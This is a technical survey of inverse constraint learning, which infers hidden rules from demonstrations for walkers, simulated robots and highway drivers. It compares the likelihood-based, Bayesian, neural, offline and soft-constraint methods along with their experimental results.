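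With 100 demonstrations and d = 0.1, the algorithm picked a feature first, then an action, then cells, and its picks agreed with the true rules. It left out the banned step up and to the left, which fewer than 9.5% of the walkers in its model would have taken when it stopped. Leaving the rule out doesn't make predictions of walkers on this trip any worse. It would matter a great deal for a robot that has to go to the top-left corner, and the missing rule can't be inferred from these recordings.

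They also varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging ten random draws for each setting, and measured the false positive rate, the share of chosen bans that were not true rules. Lowering the threshold raised this rate and adding demonstrations reduced it, as expected from the table of chance absences. The results were most misleading with fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, when the predicted behaviour matched the recordings very closely even though many of the bans were false. A good fit to a few recordings is therefore weak evidence that the learner has found the right rules.

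This test is favourable in that the simulated walkers followed exactly the probability model and reward that the learner assumed. The results therefore show how well the algorithm distinguishes rules from chance when its expected frequencies are right, but not when they are wrong.

### Sixteen people and an obstacle

The experiment with people is a better test of that. Sixteen volunteers walked from a fixed start to a fixed goal around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into one-foot-square cells and converted each walk into a sequence of cells. They fitted the nominal model's distance-based reward to walks across the empty floor, so the expected frequencies came from how people walk there. They considered only bans on cells, since they gave the learner no other features and assumed people could move freely.

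The algorithm correctly found an obstacle in the middle of the floor but didn't mark every cell the obstacle covered. The marked cells blocked the likely ways through, so the model then gave a low probability to anyone reaching the others, and banning them would have improved the fit too little. Adding them would have required a lower threshold. The 2018 method can also miss the interior of a forbidden region, although the reason there is strict logic rather than a low expected frequency of visits.

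The algorithm also marked three cells that the obstacle did not cover, plausibly because people leave some room when they pass an object. A reward based on distance does not predict this, so people would visit the cells beside the obstacle less often than the algorithm expects. Scobee and Sastry warn that lowering the threshold d to find the rest of the obstacle could produce more such errors, so adjusting d can't fix both problems.

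The method would give the same answer for a taped-off area that everyone respected, so it can't distinguish a physical limit from a rule, as with the car's engine and the speed limit. It also needs recordings free of violations, so somebody has to remove the failures first.

### From grids to moving bodies

Most physical systems move continuously rather than from cell to cell. Stocking and colleagues applied the method to one such system, a simulated pendulum, by dividing its angles and speeds into cells. Unlike a walker on a grid, a pendulum can't always enter any neighbouring cell, because one swinging fast to the left can't suddenly move right. They therefore simulated the true motion for a short time from the centre of each cell to see where it led. They also recorded every candidate region the pendulum passed through on the way, since otherwise the modelled pendulum could jump over a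 forbidden region between two steps.

With 100 candidate regions, most versions of the model ranked the true one among the five most likely after nine demonstrations. Finer cells improved the imitation of the motion but hardly improved the inference. The inference only requires estimating which regions a demonstrator would probably have crossed, and a rough model was good enough for that.

Stocking and colleagues also tried a four-dimensional pendulum whose length can change, which researchers use as a simple model of a person standing up from a chair. Five simulated demonstrations were enough for the two top-ranked regions to closely match the true one. They hope to use the method to infer which joint positions patients with lower back pain avoid. Such a limit would be useful to a doctor whether it came from pain or from a stiff joint.

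### When actions have uncertain results

The formula P(ξ) = e^R(ξ)/Z holds exactly only if the result of every action is certain. On an icy path, a walker may slip and slide closer to the goal. The formula would give that trajectory a higher probability because its reward is high, as if the walker had chosen the slide. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, correct this with the principle of maximum causal entropy, under which each choice can depend only on what the demonstrator knows at the time.

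The calculation works backwards from the end of the task. For a state x and an action a, it defines

Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + expected value of V(next state)

V(x) = log of the sum of e^Q(x, a) over the permitted actions

and the demonstrator then takes action a with probability e^(Q(x, a) − V(x)). A good average outcome makes an action more probable, while a lucky result makes no difference. A ban removes actions from the sum and lowers V. The ratio of e^V at the start with the ban to e^V without it replaces 1 − p, and the most likely ban is again the one that makes this ratio smallest without excluding a demonstration.

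When actions have uncertain results, "never enter this cell" is too strict, since anyone who walks near the cell may slip into it. McPherson and colleagues instead give each forbidden state x a risk limit ψ(x), and the demonstrator may take only actions whose chance of leading to x is at most ψ(x). A limit of 0 is a hard constraint, and a limit of 1 is no constraint. The learner sets the limit to the highest risk that any demonstrator accepted. If that would leave some nearby state without a permitted action, it raises the limit just enough to permit one. For example, if people beside a pond take steps with a 2% chance of falling in, but never riskier ones, the inferred limit is 2%.

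This changes which observations count against a rule. One recording of someone falling into the pond doesn't refute the ban, because the evidence is how risky the person's chosen step was, not whether they fell in. It also makes the edited recordings less of a problem, since the editor no longer has to remove every accident.

They tested the algorithm on 100 simulated demonstrations in a grid where each step had a 10% chance of going in one of the other seven directions. The first few bans raised the likelihood of the demonstrations enormously, but the gains became small after the fourth. The fifth ban was a true rule, but the sixth was false. The remaining true rules concerned ground that the demonstrators had not covered, and the algorithm instead banned a permitted cell at the edge of the covered area. False bans are most likely at that edge because a noisily rational walker would be more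 likely to stray there than to go farther out.

The test provides little evidence about learning people's tolerance for risk. McPherson and colleagues fixed the limit at 0.25 for every true and candidate state constraint. In this grid, a deliberate step into a neighbouring cell succeeds 90% of the time, and a slip into a particular cell happens about 1.4% of the time. Almost any limit between those two figures would therefore have permitted the same steps.

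### Keeping several explanations

All of these versions return one list of bans without showing which are nearly certain and which only just passed the threshold. Stocking and colleagues use the two-hypothesis calculation from the lawn example to give the top-ranked region a probability, but this assumes there is at most one constraint. They found that calculating probabilities for all combinations of constraints quickly becomes impractical.

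*Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) estimates these probabilities by sampling. As Liu and colleagues describe the method, each sample is a candidate forbidden set and a penalty for entering it. The learner works out how a demonstrator would behave under that candidate, calculates how probable the recordings would then be, and keeps candidates in proportion to their probability. A cell that is forbidden in 90% of the samples gets a 90% probability of being forbidden.

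In the three-route park, there are only four explanations, so their probabilities can be calculated by hand. After the ten walks, a ban on the short route is practically certain whether each ban has a prior probability of 50% or 10%. The probability of a ban on the long route depends almost entirely on the prior, rising to 78% from 50% but only to 28% from 10%. Maximum likelihood bans both routes and doesn't distinguish between them. Papadimitriou and colleagues used an uninformative prior, which weakens the tendency to forbid what nobody did but doesn't remove it. If the learner reports only the single most probable set, it will still ban both routes.

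A distribution is more useful than a list for deciding what to do next. A robot can avoid cells that are probably forbidden, or ask for a new demonstration where it is most unsure. For the long route, the new demonstration would be a walk to a destination for which that route is the natural choice. The method can also learn from fragments of trajectories, because it calculates the probability of each step separately. The penalty for entering a forbidden cell is finite, so a demonstrator's mistaken entry makes the constraint less probable without ruling it out.

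Sampling takes a lot of computation because the learner has to work out a new pattern of behaviour for each candidate, and researchers have mainly tested the method on small sets of discrete states. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, avoid that computation by having someone sort the demonstrations into groups and rank the groups. Their method can also learn that some violations are worse than others. The drawback is that the learner needs these human judgments and can't rely only on what the demonstrators never do.

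### What later methods kept

Most of the methods that followed keep the exponential model of behaviour and change other parts of the approach. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* replaces the list of candidates with a neural network that estimates whether each action is permitted, which makes continuous states manageable. This method can still forbid everything unseen, so it includes a term that penalises large constraints.

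*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) replaces the absolute ban with a penalty proportional to how serious the violation is. An earlier paper on the same method, *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021), compares it with Scobee and Sastry's method, using Scobee and Sastry's measures and treating any penalty above a cut-off as a ban. The penalty method did better with few demonstrations and a suitable cut-off, and about equally well with more demonstrations. That fits the weakness in the stopping rule, which is most likely to accept false bans when there is little data.

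Researchers took longer to drop the assumption that the learner knows the reward. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) drops it, along with the assumption that all demonstrators want the same thing. In the paper's simulated park, some walkers like grass, others like rocks, and nobody can enter the water. The learner receives ten walks of each kind, shuffled and without labels. It alternates between estimating which kind of walker made each walk and refitting the reward for each kind. It then adds bans with the same greedy search and type of threshold as in 2019.

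The method correctly identified the water as forbidden, but it also marked ordinary tiles as forbidden when neither kind of walker had visited them. On a 5-by-5 grid, its mean squared error was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for the method of McPherson and colleagues. If each cell is marked as either forbidden or permitted, those errors equal an average of less than one wrong cell in 25 and about six, respectively. Modeling the two kinds of walker separately explains little of this improvement. In a separate comparison over 50 runs, a version that fitted one reward to everybody had an error of 0.027, and the version with two rewards had an error of 0.023, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. The improvement more likely comes from learning the reward from the walks instead of taking it as given.

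Zhang and colleagues argue that likelihood-based methods as a group need a lot of data and computation, offer few guarantees of finding the right constraint, and may break the constraint while learning it. The last objection applies to successors of the 2019 algorithm that have no map and have to find out by trial what a demonstrator could have done. The 2019 algorithm itself avoids this problem because it calculates everything from a map it already has and never tries a route.

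## Simulated robots: learning constraints with and without forbidden trials

Scobee and Sastry's method works on a map divided into cells, and a moving robot is hard to describe that way. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that researchers often use for testing, has a state of 18 numbers and an action of 6, all of which vary continuously. Malik, Anwar and colleagues adapted the method to such robots in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. In their main experiments, a robot earns reward for covering ground in any direction but may not go more than 3 units behind its starting point. The learner knows the reward, can run a simulator that doesn't mark this limit, and has recordings of a robot that never crosses it.

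These robots run backwards more easily than forwards, which is why Malik and colleagues put the line behind them. Without a rule against crossing it, a robot would cross it on most runs, so recordings with no crossings are strong evidence of the rule.

### A network that scores each step

A neural network takes a state s and an action a and gives a score ζ(s, a) between 0 and 1, where 1 means permitted and 0 means forbidden. The score of a trajectory, ζ(ξ), is the product of the scores of its steps, so one forbidden step is enough to bring it to zero. These scores replace the yes-or-no constraint in Scobee and Sastry's likelihood. Training looks for the network parameters θ that maximise

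L(θ) = average over the demonstrations of [βR(ξ) + log ζ(ξ)] − log Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the sum of e^(βR(ξ)) × ζ(ξ) over all possible trajectories. As before, a good constraint makes Z small while leaving the demonstrations permitted.

A continuous body has infinitely many trajectories, so the learner can't add them up. It only needs to know in which direction to change θ, however, and that direction is

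(average of ∇log ζ(ξ) over the demonstrations) − (average of ∇log ζ(ξ) over the learner's own trajectories)

The learner generates its own trajectories with its policy, a second network that gives the probability of each action in each state. It trains this network by reinforcement learning, trying actions and raising the probability of those that lead to more reward.

The first average raises the scores of steps that the demonstrators took, and the second lowers the scores of steps that the learner took. Where both do something equally often, the two effects cancel. If the learner keeps running back past the line and the demonstrators never do, only the second average affects the scores there, so they fall. If neither goes to a place, the data don't affect its score directly. The learner now measures how often a policy trained on the same reward does an act, instead of calculating the act's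 expected frequency from a map.

Training alternates between two steps. First, the learner trains the policy to maximize reward while keeping the expected value of 1 − ζ(ξ) below a very small limit. Then it runs the policy, compares the results with the demonstrations and adjusts the scores.

Retraining the policy after every adjustment would be slow, so the learner reuses old trajectories and corrects for their age with importance weights. If a step's score has dropped from 0.9 to 0.3 since the learner recorded it, an up-to-date policy would take that step about a third as often, so the recorded step gets a weight of 0.3/0.9, or one third. The correction gets less accurate as the scores change, so the learner retrains the policy after at most ten adjustments, or sooner if the old and new policies differ too much. On HalfCheetah, training went worse without the weights or without the early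 stop.

### The term against forbidding too much

To keep the network from forbidding everything unseen, Malik and colleagues subtract δ × (1 − ζ) from the objective for every step in the demonstrations and in the learner's own trajectories, with δ at 0.5 or 0.6 in their robot experiments. This penalizes every score below 1, so the network should forbid only what it needs to.

The term gives less protection than this suggests. Suppose the objective averages both parts over the same steps. If the learner does an act that the demonstrators never do, the data push its score down with a strength proportional to 1/ζ, which is at least 1, and the extra term pushes it up with a strength proportional to δ, which is less than 1. The net effect is always to lower the score, whether the act is missing because of a rule or by chance. The term can protect an act that the demonstrators do somewhat less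 often than the learner. An act with no demonstrations is protected only if the network gives similar scores to similar steps, so that permitted steps nearby keep its score up.

The experiments also use a stricter model of the demonstrator than the formula suggests. Malik and colleagues set the bonus for varied behaviour to zero, which corresponds to an infinite β and a demonstrator who always takes the best permitted trajectory. Chou and colleagues make the same assumption when they deduce constraints from better routes that the demonstrator did not take.

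### Results on the robots

The first test is a small track on a grid. The robot should drive clockwise, and it earns 3 points each time it moves onto a tile with a dollar sign. A policy trained only on the points moves back and forth onto one of these tiles and earns more than the demonstrator, who drives around the track as intended. With a single demonstration, the method learned a constraint that stopped the back-and-forth movement.

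The learner had ten demonstrations for HalfCheetah and 45 for Ant, a four-legged robot whose state is described by 113 numbers. Both trained robots respected the line and earned about as much reward as the demonstrator. A plain classifier, trained to tell the demonstrations from the behaviour of an unconstrained robot, did much worse. Malik and colleagues also adapted a well-known imitation method to learn an extra term and add it to the known reward. This penalty-style method did as well as their own method.

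The two methods gave different results when Malik and colleagues transferred the constraint learned from Ant to other robots. One was an Ant with two legs disabled, and the other was a simple point robot rewarded for circling at a distance of 10 from the origin. About 40% of that circle lies beyond the line. Only the robots that used the constraint from the new method reached the demonstrator's level. Robots that used the penalty-style method or the classifier never crossed the line, but they earned less than a robot trained without any constraint, even though that robot's run ended when it crossed. Both methods had forbidden too much, which did no harm in the original environment because the Ant had no reason to go to the places they had wrongly ruled out.

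For the point robot, Malik and colleagues had to retrain the scoring network on position alone, because most of Ant's state describes its legs. They therefore had to know that position might matter and leg angles would not, much as Chou and colleagues had to know that slope mattered on their hillside.

### What the learner has to try

The method finds the constraint boundary only because its policy crosses it. If the policy stayed in permitted states from the start, its trajectories would soon match the demonstrations, and the scores would stop changing at whatever values they had reached.

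Malik and colleagues illustrate this with two bridges, one of which has a lion on it. The demonstrator knows about the lion and takes the longer way round. The simulator contains no lion, so the learner can safely cross the dangerous bridge there, find that it's faster, and conclude that the demonstrator must have had some reason to avoid it. A learner without a simulator would have to try the real bridge. Malik and colleagues note that for some systems, such as industrial plants, even building a simulator is difficult, and they suggest learning from stored records as a next step.

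Choosing trials more carefully can reduce how many the learner needs. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue et al.) proposes two ways to do this. One targets the largest remaining errors in the estimated costs, and the other keeps trials close to policies that might be optimal. Both have upper bounds on the number of samples needed, but neither eliminates trials.

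### Constraint or penalty?

Malik and colleagues' training contains three searches, one inside another. The innermost looks for the best policy. Around it, the learner adjusts a multiplier λ, which sets how heavily the cost of a forbidden step counts against reward and which rises for as long as the policy exceeds the limit. The outermost search looks for the cost function c itself. If J(π, f) is the total of f that policy π collects on average, the whole problem is

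maximise over c and λ, and minimise over π: J(demonstrator, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)

In words, the learner wants costs that leave the demonstrator at least as well off as any other policy.

Hugessen and colleagues point out that the cost c and the multiplier λ appear only as a product. If c has no upper limit, the learner can absorb λ into it and drop one of the searches. It then only has to learn the function subtracted from the reward r, which is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues needed the separate multiplier because their network's scores, and so its costs, can't go above 1.

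Hugessen and colleagues removed that ceiling and made some practical changes. The most useful was a penalty on the square of the learned cost, applied only to steps the demonstrators took, where the cost should be zero. They tested the result on five simulated robots, most of them barred from part of their track, with five runs of five million steps per robot. They measured how much reward a robot earned before its first violation and what share of its runs contained a violation. Across the five robots, the full version earned more reward than an existing implementation of Malik and colleagues' method on all four summary statistics and had fewer violations on three of the four.

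The two methods are hard to compare fairly because their programs train policies with different reinforcement learning algorithms. When Hugessen and colleagues tried to rebuild the older method with their own algorithm, it did badly. Results also varied a lot from run to run, and on two of the five robots the ranges for the two methods overlapped on both measures. Hugessen and colleagues conclude that the simpler method is competitive, but don't claim it is always better. The simpler method still has to try forbidden behaviour, because it collects its experience in a simulator that has no constraint.

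Yue and colleagues accept that the penalty is quicker to learn, but explain that the extra data let the learner apply a stricter condition to actions the demonstrator never chooses. A penalty is consistent with the demonstrations as long as it makes such an action no better than what the demonstrator did, so it can be arbitrarily large, even on an action that was already worse. A constraint must add cost to an untaken action if and only if that action would have earned more. To check this, the learner has to estimate what every untaken action would have earned, which takes more samples.

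A valid answer can penalize a place the demonstrator avoided because of a rule or a place the demonstrator had no wish to visit, and the recordings give the learner no basis for treating the two differently.

In the transfer tests by Yue and colleagues, the reward for reaching the goal was 1 in the version where the learner saw the demonstrations and 2, 7, 7 and 15 in the four new versions. The learned penalties were too small to outweigh the larger rewards.

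Hugessen and colleagues had already responded to this kind of objection, arguing that the function their method learns equals the usual constraint function up to a constant factor, so a robot with a new task can treat it as a constraint and find a new multiplier. In the example from Liu and colleagues, the forbidden route was worth 10 and the safe one 9, and a penalty of 2 became too small when the safe route's value fell to 7. If the robot must instead keep the learned cost near zero, training raises the multiplier, and the robot prefers the safe route once the multiplier passes 1.5. The unsafe results of Yue and colleagues are therefore evidence against reusing a penalty at its old weight, which is what they tested, but don't show whether the rescaled function would have worked.

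Rescaling can't help if the function penalises the wrong places. If it penalises a harmless shortcut, turning that penalty into a hard constraint rules out the shortcut entirely. This may have happened to the penalty-style method in Malik and colleagues' transfer test, where the robots were safe but earned very little reward. The method of Hugessen and colleagues could have the same weakness, because it keeps the penalty low only on steps that the demonstrators took and lets it grow everywhere else. Their reported experiments test each learned function on the robot and task it came from, so they don't show whether it does. There may also be no single penalty that works for several tasks at once, as *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) proves.

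The simpler method looks like the better choice for a robot that will repeat the demonstrated task. If the robot will do a different task, the evidence favours learning an explicit constraint, although nobody in this dispute has compared that directly with a rescaled penalty.

### Learning from recordings alone

A learner that has only stored recordings can't test what a demonstrator could have done. ICSDICE, which Quan and colleagues introduced in 2024, handles this with a second set of recordings. As Zhang and colleagues describe the method, one set comes from demonstrators who respect the constraint and the other from policies that may break it. The learner uses the mixed recordings to construct behaviour that earns more than the demonstrators did, and treats the places this behaviour reaches as forbidden.

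The learner runs no trials itself, but its data includes forbidden trials that something else has already run. The standard test data for five simulated robots contains 50,000 safe steps and 200,000 mixed ones, of which 23% to 74% break the rule, depending on the robot. Collecting such data from real machines could be dangerous or impossible.

Zhang and colleagues' 2026 method, Counterfactual KKT, needs only the safe recordings to learn the constraint. It works as follows:

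1. Fit a model of the dynamics to the demonstrations.
2. Pick a stretch of 24 steps from a demonstration and make 64 altered versions of its controls by adding random noise.
3. Use the model to predict where each altered version would lead from the same starting state.
4. Add up the predicted reward, plus an estimate of how much the robot could still earn from where it ends up.
5. Keep the versions that come out ahead of the demonstrator's own controls, and train a network to mark them as forbidden.

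The estimate in step 4 stops short-term gains from misleading the learner. For example, a robot that throws itself forward may cover more ground in 24 steps and then fall over.

The reasoning behind step 5 is a lemma. Take a demonstrator whose trajectory is the best of all permitted ones, and let the robot follow other controls for H steps from some point on that trajectory. Call the states and actions along the way x₀, u₀, x₁, u₁ and so on, and let V*(x) be the most that a robot at x can still earn without breaking the constraint, or minus infinity if it can't avoid breaking it. If

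r(x₀, u₀) + γr(x₁, u₁) + … + γ^(H−1) r(x_(H−1), u_(H−1)) + γ^H V*(x_H)

is greater than the same sum for the demonstrator, then at least one of the H steps breaks the constraint. Otherwise, the robot could take those steps, carry on in the best permitted way, and finish with a permitted trajectory that beats the best one, which is a contradiction.

This applies the earlier inference, that a better route the demonstrator didn't take must be forbidden, to short stretches. It assumes that the demonstrator is globally optimal, the dynamics are exact and V* is known. In practice, the learner estimates the dynamics and V* from the demonstrations, and Zhang and colleagues don't expect any of the assumptions to hold exactly. An improvement that the demonstrator missed would count as evidence of a rule. The 2018 method could allow for this by assuming that demonstrators were within some percentage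 of optimal, while Counterfactual KKT accepts any predicted gain above zero as evidence.

The lemma also shows only that at least one step in the stretch is forbidden. The network learns from the average over all 24 steps, so it also marks harmless steps on the way to a violation as forbidden.

A second part of the training keeps the learned constraint from forbidding too much. It applies a simplified form of the KKT conditions to each demonstrated step, so the network must permit the demonstrations and should place the edge of the forbidden set where the constraint seems to limit the demonstrator. Zhang and colleagues tested the two parts separately on the five robots. With only the imagined trajectories, the network rejected every step in the mixed recordings. With only the KKT conditions, it accepted too many steps on four of the five robots. With both, the share of accepted steps was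 within 12 percentage points of the true share on average.

### How good are the imagined violations?

Since these are simulations, the researchers could check the imagined trajectories against the true rules. Every trajectory the learner kept contained a violation on three robots, and 92% and 95% did on the other two. For HalfCheetah, none of the kept trajectories broke the rule at the first step, but 83% were violating it by the last. A change in the controls takes time to move the robot, so a learner that looked only one step ahead would have found no violations.

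These figures don't show how much the reward test helps to pick out trajectories that break the rules, because Zhang and colleagues give the violation rate only for trajectories that passed it. The noise has a standard deviation of 2 and the controls only run from −1 to 1, so around 60% of the altered controls end up at one limit or the other. One of the rules caps how fast four of Ant's joints may turn, and a robot moving its legs back and forth at full power will probably break it whether or not it earns more reward. Zhang and colleagues did try keeping the top 25% of trajectories by predicted gain instead of all those with a gain. This led to more violations on every robot, though the differences were often small compared with the variation between runs.

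### Mazes and robots

In four simple mazes, the learner had to map the forbidden areas from about 30,000 permitted steps. Zhang and colleagues scored each map by dividing the area shared by the true and learned regions by the total area the two covered. The mean score was 0.707 for Counterfactual KKT and 0.425 for ICSDICE, which also learned from another 7,000 mixed steps. If the true and learned regions were the same size, they would share about 83% of their area at the first score and 60% at the second.

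The largest gain was in a maze with a disc-shaped obstacle, where the overlap rose from 0.428 to 0.815. Zhang and colleagues marked the highest-scoring 15% of the map as forbidden for every method, so the test is a better measure of where each method places the forbidden area than of how much it forbids.

When a planner used the learned maps to steer from 20 starting points, it spent between 4% and 9% of its time on forbidden ground, compared with 14% to 21% for ICSDICE. Even with the true map, it spent up to 6% of its time there because the controller cut across corners.

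The robot tests use the standard data. The table gives the average number of steps in a run of 1,000 that broke the rule.

| Robot | Rule | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | forward speed at most 0.5 | 87.5 | 2.8 | 96.8% |
| Hopper | foot joint within 0.3 of straight | 110.6 | 17.6 | 84.1% |
| Ant | total speed of four joints at most 1 | 82.3 | 15.3 | 81.4% |
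| Walker | forward speed at most 1 | 170.1 | 74.3 | 56.3% |
| HalfCheetah | no further back than −3 | 83.0 | 54.3 | 34.6% |

The method did best where the rule limits what the robot is rewarded for, as with Ant's speed. Almost any imagined gain in reward there comes from going faster, so it directly indicates the rule. But the improvement was much smaller for Walker, which has the same kind of rule, so this can't be the whole explanation.

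For HalfCheetah, the difference is within the variation between the ten runs. The learned constraint scored a forbidden state higher than a permitted one 99% of the time, so the remaining violations probably came from the next stage, in which Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to act on the constraint. They trained it on the mixed recordings, after removing the steps that the constraint marked as forbidden. They kept this procedure to make the comparison with ICSDICE fair, but it means the tested robots did not learn to move from safe data alone.

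A separate experiment with the same line behind the robot shows how much it helps to know the form of a rule. The learner knew that the constraint was a limit on position and had to find only its value. From one HalfCheetah demonstration, Zhang and colleagues estimated the limit at −2.98, against a true value of −3. A version of ICSDICE that assumed the same form of rule, and also learned from suboptimal recordings, estimated −1.23. With Ant, Zhang and colleagues estimated −2.05, which was about as far off as ICSDICE's estimate of −3.99. They found that Ant's demonstration fitted the conditions for an optimum less well.

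Zhang and colleagues list several limits. The weights on the terms in the training objective depend on the environment. The method needs a known reward and its gradient, and when they replaced it with a learned reward, violations on the joint-speed task rose from 15 to 67 steps per run even in the better of two versions. Their KKT conditions treat each step separately, ignoring how one step constrains the next, because training with the full conditions failed. The quality of the imagined trajectories also depends on how well the dynamics model works far from the demonstrations, where the noisy controls take it.

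### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

Some researchers train a cautious policy directly, without inferring the constraint. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents one such method, SafeQIL. A network estimates how likely a state is to come from the demonstrations. The robot receives the ordinary reward in familiar states and a penalty in unfamiliar ones, which grows as the state looks less like those in the demonstrations. The learner also caps the value of acting in an unfamiliar state at roughly that of a comparable demonstrated step. The robot can therefore pass through an unfamiliar state and still have a reason to return to safer ones.

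SafeQIL also learns by trial in a simulator. Unlike Counterfactual KKT, it treats a state as suspect because no demonstrator went there, regardless of whether any would have wanted to.

Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on four simulated driving and navigation tasks. For each task, people used a keyboard to give 40 demonstrations that broke no rules. SafeQIL's violation score was 30% to 92% lower than that of a robot trained only on reward, but in three of the tasks it also earned much less reward. In one task, where a car has to reach buttons, the violation score fell from 299 to 70 and the reward fell from 19.5 to −3.8, compared with a reward of 14.1 for the people.

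Malik and colleagues' method did poorly on the same tests. On the basic navigation task, one set of training settings gave a violation cost of 62.6, about the same as the 61.0 for its own reinforcement learning algorithm with no constraint. Another set lowered the violation cost to 42.8, but the robot earned almost no reward. A line behind a robot that prefers to run backwards is an easy rule to infer, so the method's success there is weak evidence that it can handle scattered obstacles and human drivers.

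## Highway driving: recordings in which rules are sometimes broken

Nearly all the demonstrations in the earlier experiments obeyed the hidden rule completely, usually because a researcher had made sure of it. In motorway recordings, by contrast, most drivers keep their distance but a few tailgate.

The recordings most often used in this field are highD, a collection filmed by drone above German highways. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used them to build a test for constraint learners. They cut the recordings into 3,041 scenarios of fewer than 1,000 time steps each. In each run, the learner controls one car in one scenario, while the other cars follow their recorded paths. The car has to reach its destination in time without leaving the road or hitting anything. It must also obey a rule that the learner isn't told,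 either a speed limit of 40 m/s (144 km/h) or a minimum distance of 20 metres from other cars. The learner receives 76 numbers describing the car and its surroundings and has to work out which of them matter.

### Whose driving the learner sees

The demonstrations in this benchmark come from a simulated driver, and only the surrounding traffic comes from recordings of human drivers. Liu and colleagues wanted to score each learner against the true rule, but nobody knows exactly which rules the real drivers were following. So they chose the two rules themselves, trained the simulated driver to obey them, and discarded every run in which it broke a rule. The benchmark therefore tests whether a learner can recover a rule that a program was trained to follow, which is easier than recovering one from people.

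The researchers first tried speed limits of 30 and 35 m/s, closer to the limits in most countries. But the roads in highD have no speed limit, and in many scenarios the car was already going faster than 35 m/s when the run began, so it broke the rule before it could do anything. They also tried minimum distances of 40 and 60 metres. Sixty metres is the usual two-second gap at the average speed of about 30 m/s. Even a simulated driver that knew these rules drove badly, often leaving the road to keep its distance. The researchers settled on 20 metres, which at 30 m/s is a gap of two thirds of a second, much shorter than the recommended two seconds.

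The table gives the share of test runs in which the trained car broke the true rule, and the average reward it collected before any violation.

| Method | Speed rule: violations | Speed rule: reward | Distance rule: violations | Distance rule: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty added to the reward | 14% | −19.1 | 19% | −17.0 |
| Classifier | 33% | −0.3 | 33% | 3.8 |
| Malik and colleagues' network | 31% | 1.0 | 41% | 2.2 |
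| Distribution over constraints | 24% | −0.9 | 31% | 4.6 |

The last method is Liu and colleagues' own. Its network outputs a probability distribution over how permissible each step is, rather than a single score, and the car has to satisfy constraints sampled from that distribution. This makes the car more cautious where the data leave it unclear whether a step is permissible. Its cars broke both rules less often than those using Malik and colleagues' network, although the results varied a lot between runs. The penalty method had the fewest violations, but its cars went off the road far more often than those using the other methods.

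So demonstrations without a single violation produced cars that broke the rule in 14% to 41% of runs. Some of these violations reflect poor control rather than poor inference. Liu and colleagues warn that a policy may break a constraint even when the learner has inferred it exactly, because the training procedure doesn't guarantee that the policy will obey it. Learners can also forbid too much. On four small grids where Liu and colleagues could compare the learned map with the true one, most methods copied the demonstrator's behaviour well but usually forbade too many cells. A violation rate can't reveal this error, because a car breaks no rule by staying out of places it was free to enter.

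### One violation in a hundred drives

Suppose a learner has recordings of 100 drives by real people. In 99 of them the car stays below 40 m/s, and in one it reaches 43. The learner's model predicts that, without any rule, 30% of drives would go above 40. The table compares four explanations of the single fast drive, again assuming that the drives are independent.

| Explanation | Chance that exactly 1 drive in 100 exceeds 40 m/s |
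|---|---|
| Hard limit at 40, which everyone obeys | 0 |
| No limit, so 30% of drives exceed 40 | 1 in 70 trillion |
| Soft limit, with 5% of drives exceeding 40 | 3% |
| Soft limit, with 1% of drives exceeding 40 | 37% |

Something is clearly holding these drivers back, but a learner that considers only hard constraints has to reject the limit at 40, though it can still infer one at 43 or above. Scobee and Sastry warn in their 2019 paper that if a demonstration breaks a constraint, their algorithm may learn a less restrictive one instead. More data makes this worse, because each new driver can only raise the inferred limit, and with enough recordings the most reckless driver sets it. A method that Menner and colleagues applied to a human manipulation task in 2021 has a similar weakness. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the permitted set is the convex hull of all the observed data, the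 smallest region without dents that contains every recorded point, so one extreme recording stretches it.

A soft constraint can still hold despite the fast drive, because it limits the average cost across drives. If a drive above 40 m/s has a cost of 1 and the limit on the average is 0.05, the recorded drivers are well within it at 0.01. Drivers with no rule would average 0.30.

It is hard to decide how a robot should use the result. A soft limit of 5% lets it speed on one drive in twenty, although the recorded drivers sped on only one in a hundred. Even a limit of 1% lets the robot speed because someone else lapsed. The rule may have been absolute, in which case the robot should never break it, even though one driver did. The average cost is the same whether the rule allows occasional speeding or is absolute and was broken, and whether one driver always speeds or all of them speed occasionally.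 This may not matter much for following distance, but it would for a rule about stopping at pedestrian crossings.

Malik and colleagues' neural method looks for hard constraints but tolerates some violations in practice. Its scores never reach zero, and training compares how often the demonstrators and the learner take each action. If the demonstrators speed on 1% of drives and the learner on 30%, the push to lower the score for speeding is thirty times as strong as the push to raise it. This may be why the method held up best when Liu and colleagues made simulated robots take random actions until 20%, 50% or 80% of the recorded demonstrations contained a violation. On the HalfCheetah robot, every method did worse as that share rose, especially the classifier and the penalty method, and Malik and colleagues' method also got much worse at 80%. But random actions are a better model of clumsiness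 than of speeding, which people do to arrive sooner.

### Learning a limit on the average

Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, designed a method for learning soft constraints.

As before, J(π, f) is the average total of f under policy π, though here later steps count for less. The learner knows the reward r and fixes the limit β in advance. It then looks for a cost function c by alternating between two steps:

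1. Find the policy π that maximises J(π, r) while keeping J(π, c) ≤ β, and add it to a list.
2. Change c to make the cheapest policy on the list as costly as possible, while keeping J(demonstrator, c) ≤ β.

On the highway, the first policy might save time by speeding. Step 2 then penalizes speeding. The demonstrators rarely speed, so their average penalty stays within the limit. The next policy might drive at a legal speed but tailgate, so step 2 penalizes tailgating too. The process stops when no permitted policy earns more reward than the demonstrators.

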